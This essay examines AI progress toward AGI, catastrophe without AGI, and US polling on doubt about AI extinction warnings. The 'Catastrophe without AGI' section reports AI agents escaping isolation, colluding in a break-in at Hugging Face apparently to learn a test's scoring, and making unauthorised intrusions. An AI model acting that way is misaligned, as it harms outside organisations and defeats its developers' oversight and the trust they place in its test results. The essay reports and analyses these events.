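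It is harder to decide whether the standard setup, in which a model can carry forward only the notes it writes down, is fair to the models. OpenAI had complained about this limit in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). A human player remembers what she was thinking a moment ago, so it seems odd to deny this to a machine. ARC Prize answers that a future AGI should manage with notes alone. Either way, the same model scored 62.7 or almost 100 depending on what it could remember, which suggests that Hendrycks and colleagues were right to treat memory as a bottleneck.

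With its reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer moves than the median human on 96 percent of levels. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called this "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark" in a comment for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. But the standard run cost about $26,000 for 55 games, or around $475 a game, while ARC Prize had paid its human players less than $18 for each game they finished. The model was over 25 times as expensive as a person. Playing these games is not a job, but at that ratio Astra would fail the cost limit in the Forecasting Research Institute's definition.

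ARC Prize did not conclude that Astra was AGI. It pointed out that its games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life, and it had said when it released the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI. A doubter may suspect the foundation of changing its standard after the fact, or may think it sensible to have several standards. In March, the foundation said that its tests measure the gap that remains, so it has to write a new test whenever a model closes the gap measured by the old one.

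Companies can also prepare a model for a test, and ARC Prize believes this happened with the two earlier ARC-AGI tests, on purpose or by accident. Google's Gemini 3 used the correct color code for the puzzles in its reasoning without being told it. Training on thousands of imitation games could inflate scores on the new test in the same way. ARC Prize keeps its scoring games private to prevent this, and it did not claim that Astra had been prepared for the test.

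Mathematics is the other field where the gap closed quickly. FrontierMath is a benchmark of research-level problems run by the research group Epoch AI. When Epoch launched the benchmark's hardest tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of the problems. By September 2026, after Epoch had dropped or corrected faulty problems, Astra had solved 42 of the remaining 43. It then solved the last one. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer be used to tell strong models apart.

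The announcement about the Riemann Hypothesis followed in November. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This leaves little room for errors in the reasoning, though people must still confirm that the program states the right theorem. Anyone who said in 2025 that language models only recombine what they have read would have trouble explaining this result.

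AI progress has also outpaced some forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a task AI would complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026. The record was then an hour and a half. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, and the median member of the public predicted 3. METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos three days before the survey closed, so the public's forecast for December had already come true in May. ARC Prize also wrongly expected AI to need many more moves than people even in the games it solved.

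But forecasters have also expected too much. Musk's five-year forecast expired in 2023. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows that in 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved their AGI forecasts to later dates, and in 2026 they moved them earlier again. Readers could easily miss the second change. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026), published in October, presented Kokotajlo's January estimate as new.

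The same article cites a March 2025 survey that skeptics often quote. The survey, by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), found that 76 percent of 475 researchers thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The evidence at the time supported their view. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) had described the first ARC-AGI test as unbeaten after five years. Two months after the survey, the best AI score on the test's successor was 3 percent, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025).

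The 76 percent may have been right about scaling. ARC Prize credits much of the later improvement to models that reason at length before they answer, not just to larger training runs. But the researchers answered the survey before that improvement, so it can't show how far away AGI is in late 2026.

So the first premise holds in a weaker form. Nobody has shown that a current system is AGI under any of the three definitions, and under the strictest, AGI could be decades away. But doubters have less reason than they had a year ago to be confident that the remaining gap is wide and will take a long time to close.

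### Catastrophe without AGI

The second premise, that only AGI could cause a catastrophe, is easier to test because AI systems that nobody calls AGI have already done damage their makers did not intend.

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days after it ended, and OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

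Ten days later, Anthropic disclosed the three break-ins by its own models, dating back to April. In September it emerged that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites over the summer. The organizations concerned had not authorized any of this activity.

An attacker also doesn't need the reliability that an employer needs. A system that fails half the time is poorly suited to accounting. But if it can attempt a break-in five times, and a failure has no consequences and doesn't affect the next attempt, it has a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real defenders learn from failed attacks, so the true figure would be lower, but the gap between 50 and 80 percent reliability is much less reassuring about attacks than about jobs.

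In their paper on AGI, Hendrycks and colleagues list other kinds of AI that could arrive before or after it. These include "Pandemic AI", which could engineer and produce a dangerous new pathogen, and "Cyberwarfare AI", which could run a sophisticated campaign against power grids or financial systems. Either kind could get a mediocre score on the ten abilities they use to measure AGI and still kill many people.

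The break-ins support a more modest concern, that developers can lose control of their agents for a while without noticing, but they are not evidence that AI will cause extinction. The agents had a narrow goal, people found out within days, and OpenAI contained the agents. To end humanity or take permanent control from it, a system would have to withstand everything governments and companies did to stop it, and these incidents don't show that any current system could.

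A doubter can make the second premise more plausible by changing "catastrophe" to "extinction", since most accounts of extinction involve a machine that outwits all human resistance. An engineered pandemic is a possible counterexample, because people could supply the intention and the laboratory, and the AI would need to supply only the expertise. But the revised argument would apply only to warnings of extinction, not to warnings about hacking, pandemics and attacks on infrastructure.

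### Overpopulation on Mars

In 2015 Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who then led research at the Chinese technology company Baidu, gave a famous version of the third premise when he compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison works because nobody lives on Mars, and people would have centuries to see overpopulation there coming.

Stuart Russell, quoted by Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, replied that Ng had picked the wrong comparison. Nobody was trying to send billions of people to Mars, he argued, but companies were already spending huge sums to make AI more capable. He thought a closer comparison was planning to settle everyone on Mars without asking how they would find air, water and food.

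Russell is right about the effort, and spending has grown enormously since. But he doesn't answer the best argument on Ng's side, which is about how little we know of what AGI will look like rather than how far away it is. In a 2015 interview that Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy cite, the computer scientist Michael Littman compared designing safeguards for AGI to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. People who don't know what a machine will look like may spend years protecting themselves against the wrong one. This was a serious objection in 2015. It is weaker now that researchers can study agents that break out of tests, though the systems they worry about most may turn out to work differently.

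The distance to AGI is by itself a poor reason to delay work on safeguards. Suppose adequate safeguards would take fifteen years to develop, though nobody knows the real figure. Suppose also that AGI arrives this century and that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel is right about the timing, with a 50 percent chance by 2050.

For a 50 percent chance of having the safeguards ready in time, people would have to start work on them in 2035 and finish by 2050. Someone who heard only the median could reasonably conclude that there was no hurry.

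For a 90 percent chance of finishing before AGI arrives, they would have to finish by the date when AGI is only 10 percent likely to have arrived. The panel's summary doesn't give that date, but it gives a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2039, so the date must be earlier, and the work would have had to start before 2024. If the probability rises in a straight line from zero in 2026, it reaches 10 percent in 2031, and the work should have started in 2016, the year after Ng made his joke. Starting from nothing in 2026 would give them about a 70 percent chance.

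These dates assume that AGI will arrive. Including the panel's 20 percent chance that it won't arrive before 2100 moves the start date for even odds from 2035 to about 2042, but the start date for 90 percent odds only from 2016 to 2017. People who want to be fairly safe have to plan for the early end of the forecast, and doubts about whether AGI will ever come barely change it.

A doubter can still dispute the fifteen-year figure. If most of the work can be done only on systems close to AGI, as Littman's comparison suggests, then starting early helps less than the arithmetic implies. If the safeguards would take two years, then under this panel's forecast nobody needed to begin in 2016. But AGI being decades away isn't enough to make a warning unnecessary, just as a home buyer would still want to hear about a flood risk if the average flood there were 25 years away. The doubter also has to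 say how long the preparations would take.

### What the warners say about today's systems

The argument would be strongest if people who warn about AI risk claimed that AGI already existed, but few of them do. The 2023 statement on extinction doesn't mention AGI. Hendrycks, whose organization published the statement, and Bengio, who signed it, are the lead author and a co-author of the paper that gave GPT-5 a score of 57. In October 2025, they and their colleagues thought a score of 100 was unlikely within the next year. Alex Turner, a former researcher at Google DeepMind, told an NDTV conference in October 2026 that superintelligence might be a year to 18 months away, but he was still talking about a system that did not exist. He also said that current models struggle with some tasks people find easy.

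Musk is an exception, because he has both warned of an immortal AI dictator and welcomed the world to the "Singularity" when he heard about the Riemann proof. But he was celebrating when he made the second remark, and he sells AI. Pointing out that today's chatbots make silly mistakes is a good answer to people who announce that superintelligence is here, but it doesn't address fears about the systems of 2035.

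The argument that AGI is far off counts against warnings that give an early date, such as Coxon's about the end of the decade or the one from Tristan Harris's friends about whether their children will reach high school. If the disaster requires AGI or something more powerful, evidence that AGI is more than a few years away is also evidence against those dates. A viewer who trusts the Forecasting Research Institute's panel should think Harris's friends are probably wrong. But that is no reason to dismiss Hinton or Bengio, who could be right about the danger even if AGI doesn't arrive until 2050.

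## How many people doubt the warnings

Most Americans say AI worries them, but about one in four doubts the gravest warnings, judging by a poll at the end of September 2026. Pollsters asked adults, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 38 percent were very concerned, 35 percent were somewhat concerned, and 25 percent were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

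Other questions give very different numbers, because people can worry about a disaster without expecting it. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 5 percent chance that AI will end humanity. She could truthfully say that this concerns her and that preventing it should be a global priority. She could also truthfully say that it is unlikely, that rent and health care matter more to her vote, and that she doesn't trust the company heads who talk about it. A pollster could count her as a believer or a doubter, depending on the question.

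### Worry without priority

Agreement can vary widely even when the wording stays the same. In a July 2023 YouGov survey of 1,001 American voters, 70 percent agreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement. When the Harvard Undergraduate Association put the same sentence to 273 students in 2024, about 40 percent agreed. Kestin and Soares report both results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) but caution that the surveys covered different people at different times.

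People can also agree with the statement without choosing between AI and other problems. Pollsters learn more about an issue's salience, meaning how high people rank it among the problems they care about, by making them choose. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach works, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues say that in this survey and others, around 60 percent of people were concerned about losing control of AI. But respondents considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment.

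The gap was even wider in an American poll a year later. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran from 29 May to 3 June. Twenty-seven percent said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6 percent put AI among their top two issues. About 2 percent of all voters did both, and the other 25 percent who expected extinction ranked other issues higher.

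"Don't care" is a harsh description of these voters. Someone who expects a disaster in 2080 may still vote based on this year's rent, or may think that voting won't prevent the disaster. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, brought up *The Terminator* in an interview for the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). His main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job. He said of AI's direction, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

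People can also fear the technology while distrusting those who warn about it. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 74 percent of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies and 73 percent were concerned about human survival, so at least 47 percent must have been both distrustful and concerned. Distrust of company leaders is therefore a poor measure of how many people reject their warnings.

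### Counting the doubters

No major American poll in 2026 appears to have asked directly whether the dangers of AI are exaggerated, so any figure for the number of doubters is an estimate based on answers to other questions.

One of the closest measures of this doubt comes from a poll of 2,064 American adults that the research firm Public First conducted for Politico on 13–15 September. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 17 percent chose the highest level of risk that AI would destroy humanity, 20 percent called the risk significant and 26 percent called it moderate. A Russian summary of the same poll, 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом*, adds that 15 percent saw a very small risk and 7 percent saw no threat.

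In an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, a third of adults saw a high risk of AI causing human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Many more saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73 percent) or eliminating many jobs (65 percent).

| Who counts as a doubter | Share of respondents | Poll, 2026 | Reported by |
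|---|---|---|---|
| Sees no threat to humanity | 7% | Politico, September | 72news.ru |
| Sees no threat or a very small risk | 22% | Politico, September | 72news.ru |
| Is not so concerned, or not at all concerned, about human survival | 25% | Quinnipiac, September | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Does not see a high risk of extinction | About 67% | ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | The Pulse of NH |
| Does not say extinction is likely | About 73% | The Argument, May–June | Jain |

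The last two rows include people with no opinion. Even so, the share of doubters can be 7 percent or 73 percent depending on the claim being doubted. Very few Americans think there is no danger, but most don't say that extinction is likely. Even Geoffrey Hinton, who estimates the chance at 10 to 20 percent, would count as a doubter by the test in the last row.

### How questions change the answers

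Offering a middle answer in a survey can make both optimists and pessimists seem rarer. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five American surveys for Our World in Data. All five found more people negative about AI than positive, but by very different margins. When Gallup (2026) let people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, 52 percent did, while 39 percent said it does more harm and 9 percent said more good. When Quinnipiac asked a similar question in March without a middle answer, 55 percent said more harm and 34 percent said more good.

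The missing middle answer may not explain the whole difference, because Quinnipiac asked about people's daily lives and Gallup asked about society. But if it explains most of the difference, then people who choose the middle tend to lean toward optimism when they have to pick a side.

Roser excluded surveys of opt-in panels, which anyone can join, because their results can be badly wrong. In one such survey, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that "the Holocaust is a myth". When Pew asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, 3 percent agreed. People who click carelessly or as a joke have the largest effect on answers that few others would give. This is a reason to be cautious about the extreme answers in online polls such as Politico's, including the 17 percent and the 7 percent.

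News reports can also distort how frightened people are. The Blaze says that the 17 percent believe AI "will almost certainly destroy humanity". 72news.ru says they consider such an outcome "almost certainly" possible, which is a much weaker belief.

Asking for a probability avoids some of these problems, but the choice of ranges creates others. Kestin and Soares asked the audience at a public talk to choose from seven ranges. The lowest, "under 5%", groups people who think extinction is impossible with people who give it a 4 percent chance. They labeled the next range, 5 to 20 percent, "unlikely", and it covers Hinton's entire estimate. They also told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised their estimates.

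Their audience was also unusual, because its members had chosen to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, 93 percent of those who completed both surveys agreed with the 2023 statement.

### Before and after the break-ins

Americans had become more concerned about AI well before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their agents' break-ins in July 2026. In a Pew survey of 3,488 adults from 22–28 June, 52 percent said the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel "more concerned than excited", 9 percent said the reverse, and 37 percent felt both equally (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). The share who were more concerned than excited had risen from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and had stayed within two points of that since.

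The average stayed steady, but age groups moved in opposite directions. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 42 to 55 percent among adults under 30 and fell from 59 to 47 percent among people aged 50 to 64.

In Gallup's surveys, the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in May 2026. Pew's surveys did not show this dip. Both organizations use large, randomly recruited panels, so the difference probably comes from the questions they asked. Neither set of surveys can show the effect of the break-ins, because both ended before the disclosures.

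Two other polls repeated questions from earlier surveys. The Quinnipiac University Poll found in September that 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55 percent in March. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 39 percent said that AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36 percent in August. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* notes that this was the highest figure since pollsters first asked the question in March. But if the August sample was about the same size, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly four points. August is also a poor baseline because the break-ins had already come to light in July.

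In May YouGov (2026) found that 71 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. In October the Los Angeles Times reported that 64 percent thought so in a poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC. Pollsters recruit people differently, so a gap of seven points is weak evidence that anyone changed their mind, let alone that the break-ins calmed people down.

There is little sign that general attitudes have changed much. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 percent of respondents said they had followed reports that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, so people had not simply missed the news. More likely, a break-in at a company most people have never heard of doesn't change what they think AI will do to their daily lives. It might change what they think about extinction, but nobody seems to have asked the same representative sample about that shortly before July and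 again afterwards. The Argument's finding that only 6 percent ranked AI highly predates the disclosures, so more people may rank it highly now.

### Who doubts most

Democrats are much more likely than Republicans to think the danger is serious. In the October poll that The Pulse of NH describes, 24 percent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 34 percent of independents and 40 percent of Democrats. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 29 percent of Republicans and 53 percent of Democrats called AI's risks "very serious" in September.

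The partisan difference almost disappears when everyone who sees at least some risk is counted. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 84 percent of Republicans, 85 percent of Democrats and 87 percent of independents considered AI at least somewhat risky for society. Republicans are therefore more likely than Democrats to think the risk is modest, but only slightly more likely to think there is none.

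This division between liberals and conservatives is new. In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, the figure had risen to 61 percent among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44 percent. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax". If he influenced conservatives, he seems to have kept their concern from rising rather than reduced it.

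The best evidence on sex and income is Seismic's 2025 survey. Trippenbach and colleagues say that men and better-off people were more optimistic about AI, while women and people with lower incomes were more worried about its negative effects. Only 31 percent of all respondents were confident that AI would benefit humanity. General optimism about AI probably goes together with doubt that it will cause extinction, though the two aren't the same.

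People who use AI tend to think better of it. YouGov (2026) found in March that 62 percent of Americans who had seen others use AI but never used it themselves expected it to affect society mostly or entirely negatively, compared with 47 percent of all Americans. Using AI may reassure people, or people who dislike it may refuse to try it. The first explanation fits young adults less well, because McClain and Park note that most of them use chatbots and their concern has kept rising.

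Most people who know that AI makes mistakes don't seem to conclude that it is harmless, though the argument that AI is too unreliable to be dangerous may be common among critics. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison survey, 74 percent of respondents knew that AI could be wrong even when it gave a definitive answer. About 85 percent thought it at least somewhat risky, so most respondents must have held both views.

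Comparisons between countries are less reliable. Politico's September poll covered 12,407 people in the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. According to 72news.ru, the share who see risks in uncontrolled AI development ranged from 45.1 percent in Germany to 50.8 percent in Britain. But its American figure, 47.7 percent, matches the 48 percent who, according to The Blaze, wanted to pause AI development, so the 72news.ru figures probably measure support for a pause. Spain may be less worried than the others, since 39.8 percent of people there wanted development to continue, compared with 31 percent of Americans.

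### The public and AI researchers

The public seems to be more alarmed than the typical AI researcher. Kestin and Soares took their question about probability from a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues. That survey let researchers give any probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median of the 1,321 answers was 5 percent. The mean was higher, at 16.2 percent, because a minority gave much higher numbers. The survey also asked about extinction in other ways, which probably explains the higher figure that Scott Alexander took from it.

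Polls of the public mostly use words where this survey used percentages, so the comparison is rough. At least half of the researchers put the chance at 5 percent or less. In Politico's poll, only 22 percent of Americans said the risk was very small or nonexistent. Unless many Americans would call a 5 percent chance a moderate or significant risk, they are more worried than the researchers were. Some would, since a 5 percent chance of everyone dying is not small. Researchers may also have become more worried since 2023.

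In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in views of more ordinary uses of AI. They asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to rate short scenarios, such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". Each person rated 15 of the 71 scenarios for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. The experts generally saw less risk and more benefit than the public did. They also thought the scenarios more likely to happen, so their lower concern didn't come from a belief that AI would achieve little.

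Experts may be calmer because they understand the technology better, but people who find AI frightening may also be less likely to make a career of it. Kestin and Soares raise the second possibility about AI researchers, though Soares has an interest in the question too, as president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book discussed at the Harvard event.

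## Why people disbelieve the warnings

Campaigners who want the public to worry more about AI offer several psychological explanations for why it doesn't. Trippenbach and colleagues say that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast things can grow, have never lived through anything like an AI takeover, and associate the idea with films. Researchers studying AI seem to have tested only the explanation about growth, and they looked at beliefs about what AI can do, not whether it will kill anyone. The campaigners borrowed the other explanations from research on different subjects.

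These explanations treat disbelief as a mistake, but people can doubt a warning for a bad reason and still be right. A skeptic could explain belief in the warnings the same way. For instance, people judge an event more likely when they can easily think of examples, and anyone who has seen *The Terminator* can easily think of an AI turning on humans.

### Avoiding thoughts of death

According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people anxious, and they ease the anxiety by clinging to their culture's values, which make their lives feel meaningful. Trippenbach and colleagues apply this to AI. They think a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* catches people's attention, then makes them defensive, so they dismiss the message and hold on to what they already believed.

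For this to work, a reminder has to make people think of death, and that thought then has to make them defensive. Psychologists have good evidence for the first step. In an experiment in 22 laboratories across 11 countries, more than 3,000 people wrote about either their own death or dental pain (Rife, Lambert and colleagues, 2025, *Registered Replication Report*). Some then filled in the missing letters of words such as "COFF _ _", which can become "coffee" or "coffin". Writing about death led people to produce more death-related words, especially if they did the word task immediately.

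The evidence for the second step is much weaker. In a 1994 experiment, Americans who had thought about their own deaths showed a stronger preference for the writer of a pro-American essay over the writer of an anti-American one. *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019) reports an attempt to repeat this in 21 American laboratories with more than 2,200 people. About half the laboratories took detailed advice from the original researchers and other experts, and the rest worked out their own procedure. Neither group found the effect. The average difference was 0.07 standard deviations, small enough to be chance.

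Klein and colleagues don't claim to have disproved the theory. They collected their data around the 2016 presidential election, and one of the original researchers had said he or she would not have run the study then. But *Not so terrifying after all?* describes more failed replications, so the theory is weak support for a claim about AI.

Even if the effect is real, it doesn't clearly predict disbelief. People who feel threatened are supposed to defend the worldview they already have, and someone who already distrusts technology companies could defend hers by believing the warning. Avoidance also seems more likely to make people change the subject than disagree. That would fit the American voters who told pollsters that AI would probably cause extinction and then ranked other issues higher, though more immediate worries, such as rent, would explain their ranking equally well. Trippenbach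 and colleagues admit that warnings of mortal danger moved people like themselves to act. They suggest that people in AI safety are unusual in this respect, but they offer no test of that either.

### Underestimating growth

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to imagine exponential growth as a straight line. Suppose an AI system can do tasks that take a person one hour, and the length of task it can do doubles every four months. After four months it can do two-hour tasks. Someone who expects another hour every four months will predict seven-hour tasks after two years, but the right answer is 64 hours. Psychologists have documented this mistake since the 1970s, and *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* notes that even people with advanced education in mathematics make it.

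People underestimated exponential growth during the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants guessed the number of cases on each of five days in March 2020. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and on average they underestimated the growth by 45.7 percent. Correcting the mistake made people more willing to support precautions. A similar experiment on AI would show whether this bias contributes to doubt about the warnings.

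Nathan Meikle, who teaches business at the University of Kansas, found that people tend to underestimate AI capabilities because of exponential growth bias, according to the university's *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*. This is direct evidence about AI, but someone who is wrong about what a machine will be able to do may still be right about whether it will be dangerous.

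Forecasting records fit the explanation but don't prove it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that in 2021 forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve on two difficult tests, one of mathematics and one of general knowledge. They did so again in a follow-up contest for 2023, and AI experts underestimated progress more than the other forecasters. The forecasters may have misjudged the curve, but they may also have failed to foresee a new method, which is a different mistake.

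Researchers also dispute whether the curve is exponential. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data on the length of tasks AI can do and concluded that the steepest part was already over. METR's later estimates make that hard to believe, since they roughly tripled between Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and an early version of Mythos. But Ge and colleagues mainly wanted to show how fragile such forecasts are, and a few more months of data can't show how long the growth will last.

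A person may doubt a forecast because she understands exponential growth well. One of the experts Field surveyed complained that a reading about AI progress extrapolated naively from a graph. By the same logic, the expert wrote, transistors would eventually become smaller than the shortest length that has meaning in physics. The expert understood exponential growth but thought that curves flatten, and would need evidence about this particular curve to think otherwise.

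### Nothing to compare it with

Trippenbach and colleagues think people find the danger hard to accept because nobody has experienced losing control to a superintelligence. They cite the self-reference effect, the tendency to remember information better when it relates to oneself, and point out that web searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the 2023 statement. Parents could easily imagine losing a child to a suicide linked to a chatbot, and searches for "AI regulation" rose in late August 2025, when the press was covering such deaths, including that of a teenager named Adam Raine.

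Searches measure curiosity, though, and the self-reference effect concerns memory, so neither shows what people believe. Many people may think extinction is possible and never look it up, as most people never look up asteroid impacts. Familiarity with AI doesn't reliably make people more worried either. In YouGov's polling, Americans who had never used AI were gloomier about it than the public as a whole.

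Nuclear war is a difficult case for this explanation, because it frightened millions of people who had never experienced it. Trippenbach and colleagues reasonably reply that everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that many people in the postwar decades remembered bombed cities. By the same reasoning, the break-ins of 2026 might one day give people a reference point for AI, although stealing a file is far less destructive than bombing a city.

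Films give people something to compare AI with, but it may be the wrong thing. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports a July 2019 survey of 10,005 people in eight countries. Forty percent said they had learned about AI from films or television shows, and 13 percent from using products that contained it. When asked what feelings AI brought to mind, 24 percent gave answers that the researchers classed as futuristic, including mentions of robots, aliens and Skynet as well as plainer remarks about the future.

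Trippenbach and colleagues worry that such associations make an AI takeover seem like something from a supervillain story. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, says people often laugh when they first hear about the danger, which discourages others from raising it. It quotes the AI researcher Jeff Clune saying that admitting to worry was once "almost dangerous from a career perspective". By keeping worried experts quiet, laughter could make doubt look more common among experts than it was.

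But films can also make people believe the warnings. One American told Kelley and colleagues that AI "ALWAYS ends badly" in science fiction and seemed amazed that anyone was still building it. The survey shows where people had heard about AI before ChatGPT existed, but not whether the films made them more or less afraid. Documentary makers keep including a clip from *The Terminator*, and researchers could test its effect by showing people the same warning with and without it.

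### What experts know about safety research

Another explanation is that doubters haven't read the arguments. Field asked his 111 AI experts how well they knew several ideas from safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the technical name for Jeffrey Ladish's argument in *The AI Doc* that machines would seek power. Only 21 percent knew it well or fairly well, and 63 percent had at most heard of it. (Field's abstract wrongly gives 21 percent as the share who had heard of it at all.)

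Experts who knew the idea less well were more likely to say that people overstate the risk of catastrophe, but the relationship was weak. The correlation was −0.23, on a scale where zero means no relationship and −1 a perfect negative one, so knowledge of the idea accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in the answers. Among experts who knew the term "scalable oversight," meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 percent agreed that "we can always just turn off" a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 percent of the others. But fewer than a quarter of the experts knew the term, so the 15 percent is only about four people.

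Field suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. That may be true, but worry could also come first, since few people learn the vocabulary of a field they think is pointless. The people who know astrology's technical terms best are probably also the most likely to believe in it, but that doesn't mean skeptics doubt it because they haven't studied it. About one in ten of Field's respondents were safety researchers, most of whom he had reached through the fellowship program that supported his work. Their jobs require them to know these ideas, and they presumably took the jobs because they were worried.

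The survey also found that the most worried experts knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning than the others did. A doubter could argue from this that they worry because they don't understand how the systems work, but that inference would be as weak as the one about safety research, and for the same reason.

To try to separate cause from effect, Field randomly gave each expert one of four short texts and asked about their beliefs before and after they read it. Three warned about technology: Stuart Russell's explanation of the dangers of AI, an older essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth was a *Wired* article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Beliefs moved slightly toward concern, but not by enough to rule out chance.

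If ignorance were the main reason for doubt, reading the arguments should have reduced it. But people learn little from five minutes of reading, and only 87 people got past this part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so the test would have missed anything but a large effect. At least one reader clearly understood the argument and rejected it, complaining that there was "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

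### Different premises

Some doubters know the arguments thoroughly but start from different premises. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to break down what guests said about AI on the *Lex Fridman Podcast* between 2018 and March 2026. They sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values, then compared every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different speaker. In 82 percent of the 9,182 pairs, one person could not consistently hold both conclusions.

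The guests disagreed more about causes and forecasts than about current facts. Current facts made up about 39 percent of the premises in these arguments but only 19 percent of the underlying disagreements. Claims about causes accounted for 40 percent of the disagreements, forecasts for 26 percent and values for 11 percent. An earlier project in which opposing experts argued for months also found that they differed mainly over causes and forecasts.

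Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI can be kept safe. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. He points out that new technologies have always produced countermeasures, and he thinks people will have AI assistants that block manipulative AI as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy compares controlling a superintelligence to keeping the most complicated program ever written free of bugs for a century or more, and he adds that with existential risks there is no second chance.

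The history of countermeasures is good evidence for LeCun's view only if people would survive the first serious AI failure and learn from it, because every example in that history comes from a danger that somebody survived. Better evidence about whether people could recover from such failures could therefore change either man's conclusion more than further argument about what today's chatbots can do.

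Michael Shermer objects that doomsday scenarios need a long chain of ifs. Koçak and colleagues also found that, across all AI topics, pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47, so if needing many premises weakens a conclusion, it weakens the optimistic ones nearly as much.

Podcast guests are not the general public, and the reasons they give may not be the ones that persuaded them. Koçak and colleagues also did not try to judge whose premises were true. But their results make it harder to attribute all disbelief to bias, because someone who accepts LeCun's premises can doubt the warnings without fearing death or struggling with arithmetic.

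### Three alarming stories

Most people can't judge premises about superintelligence, but they can remember how earlier stories about alarming AI turned out. Some also distrust AI companies' motives. Three stories gave the public reason to be wary even of well-meaning people.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several plausible paragraphs on almost any subject. It released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one to produce fake news, impersonate others and send spam. Newspapers reported that the model might be too dangerous to release. OpenAI published larger versions over the following months, and that August two graduate students announced their own copy. In November OpenAI released the full model and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

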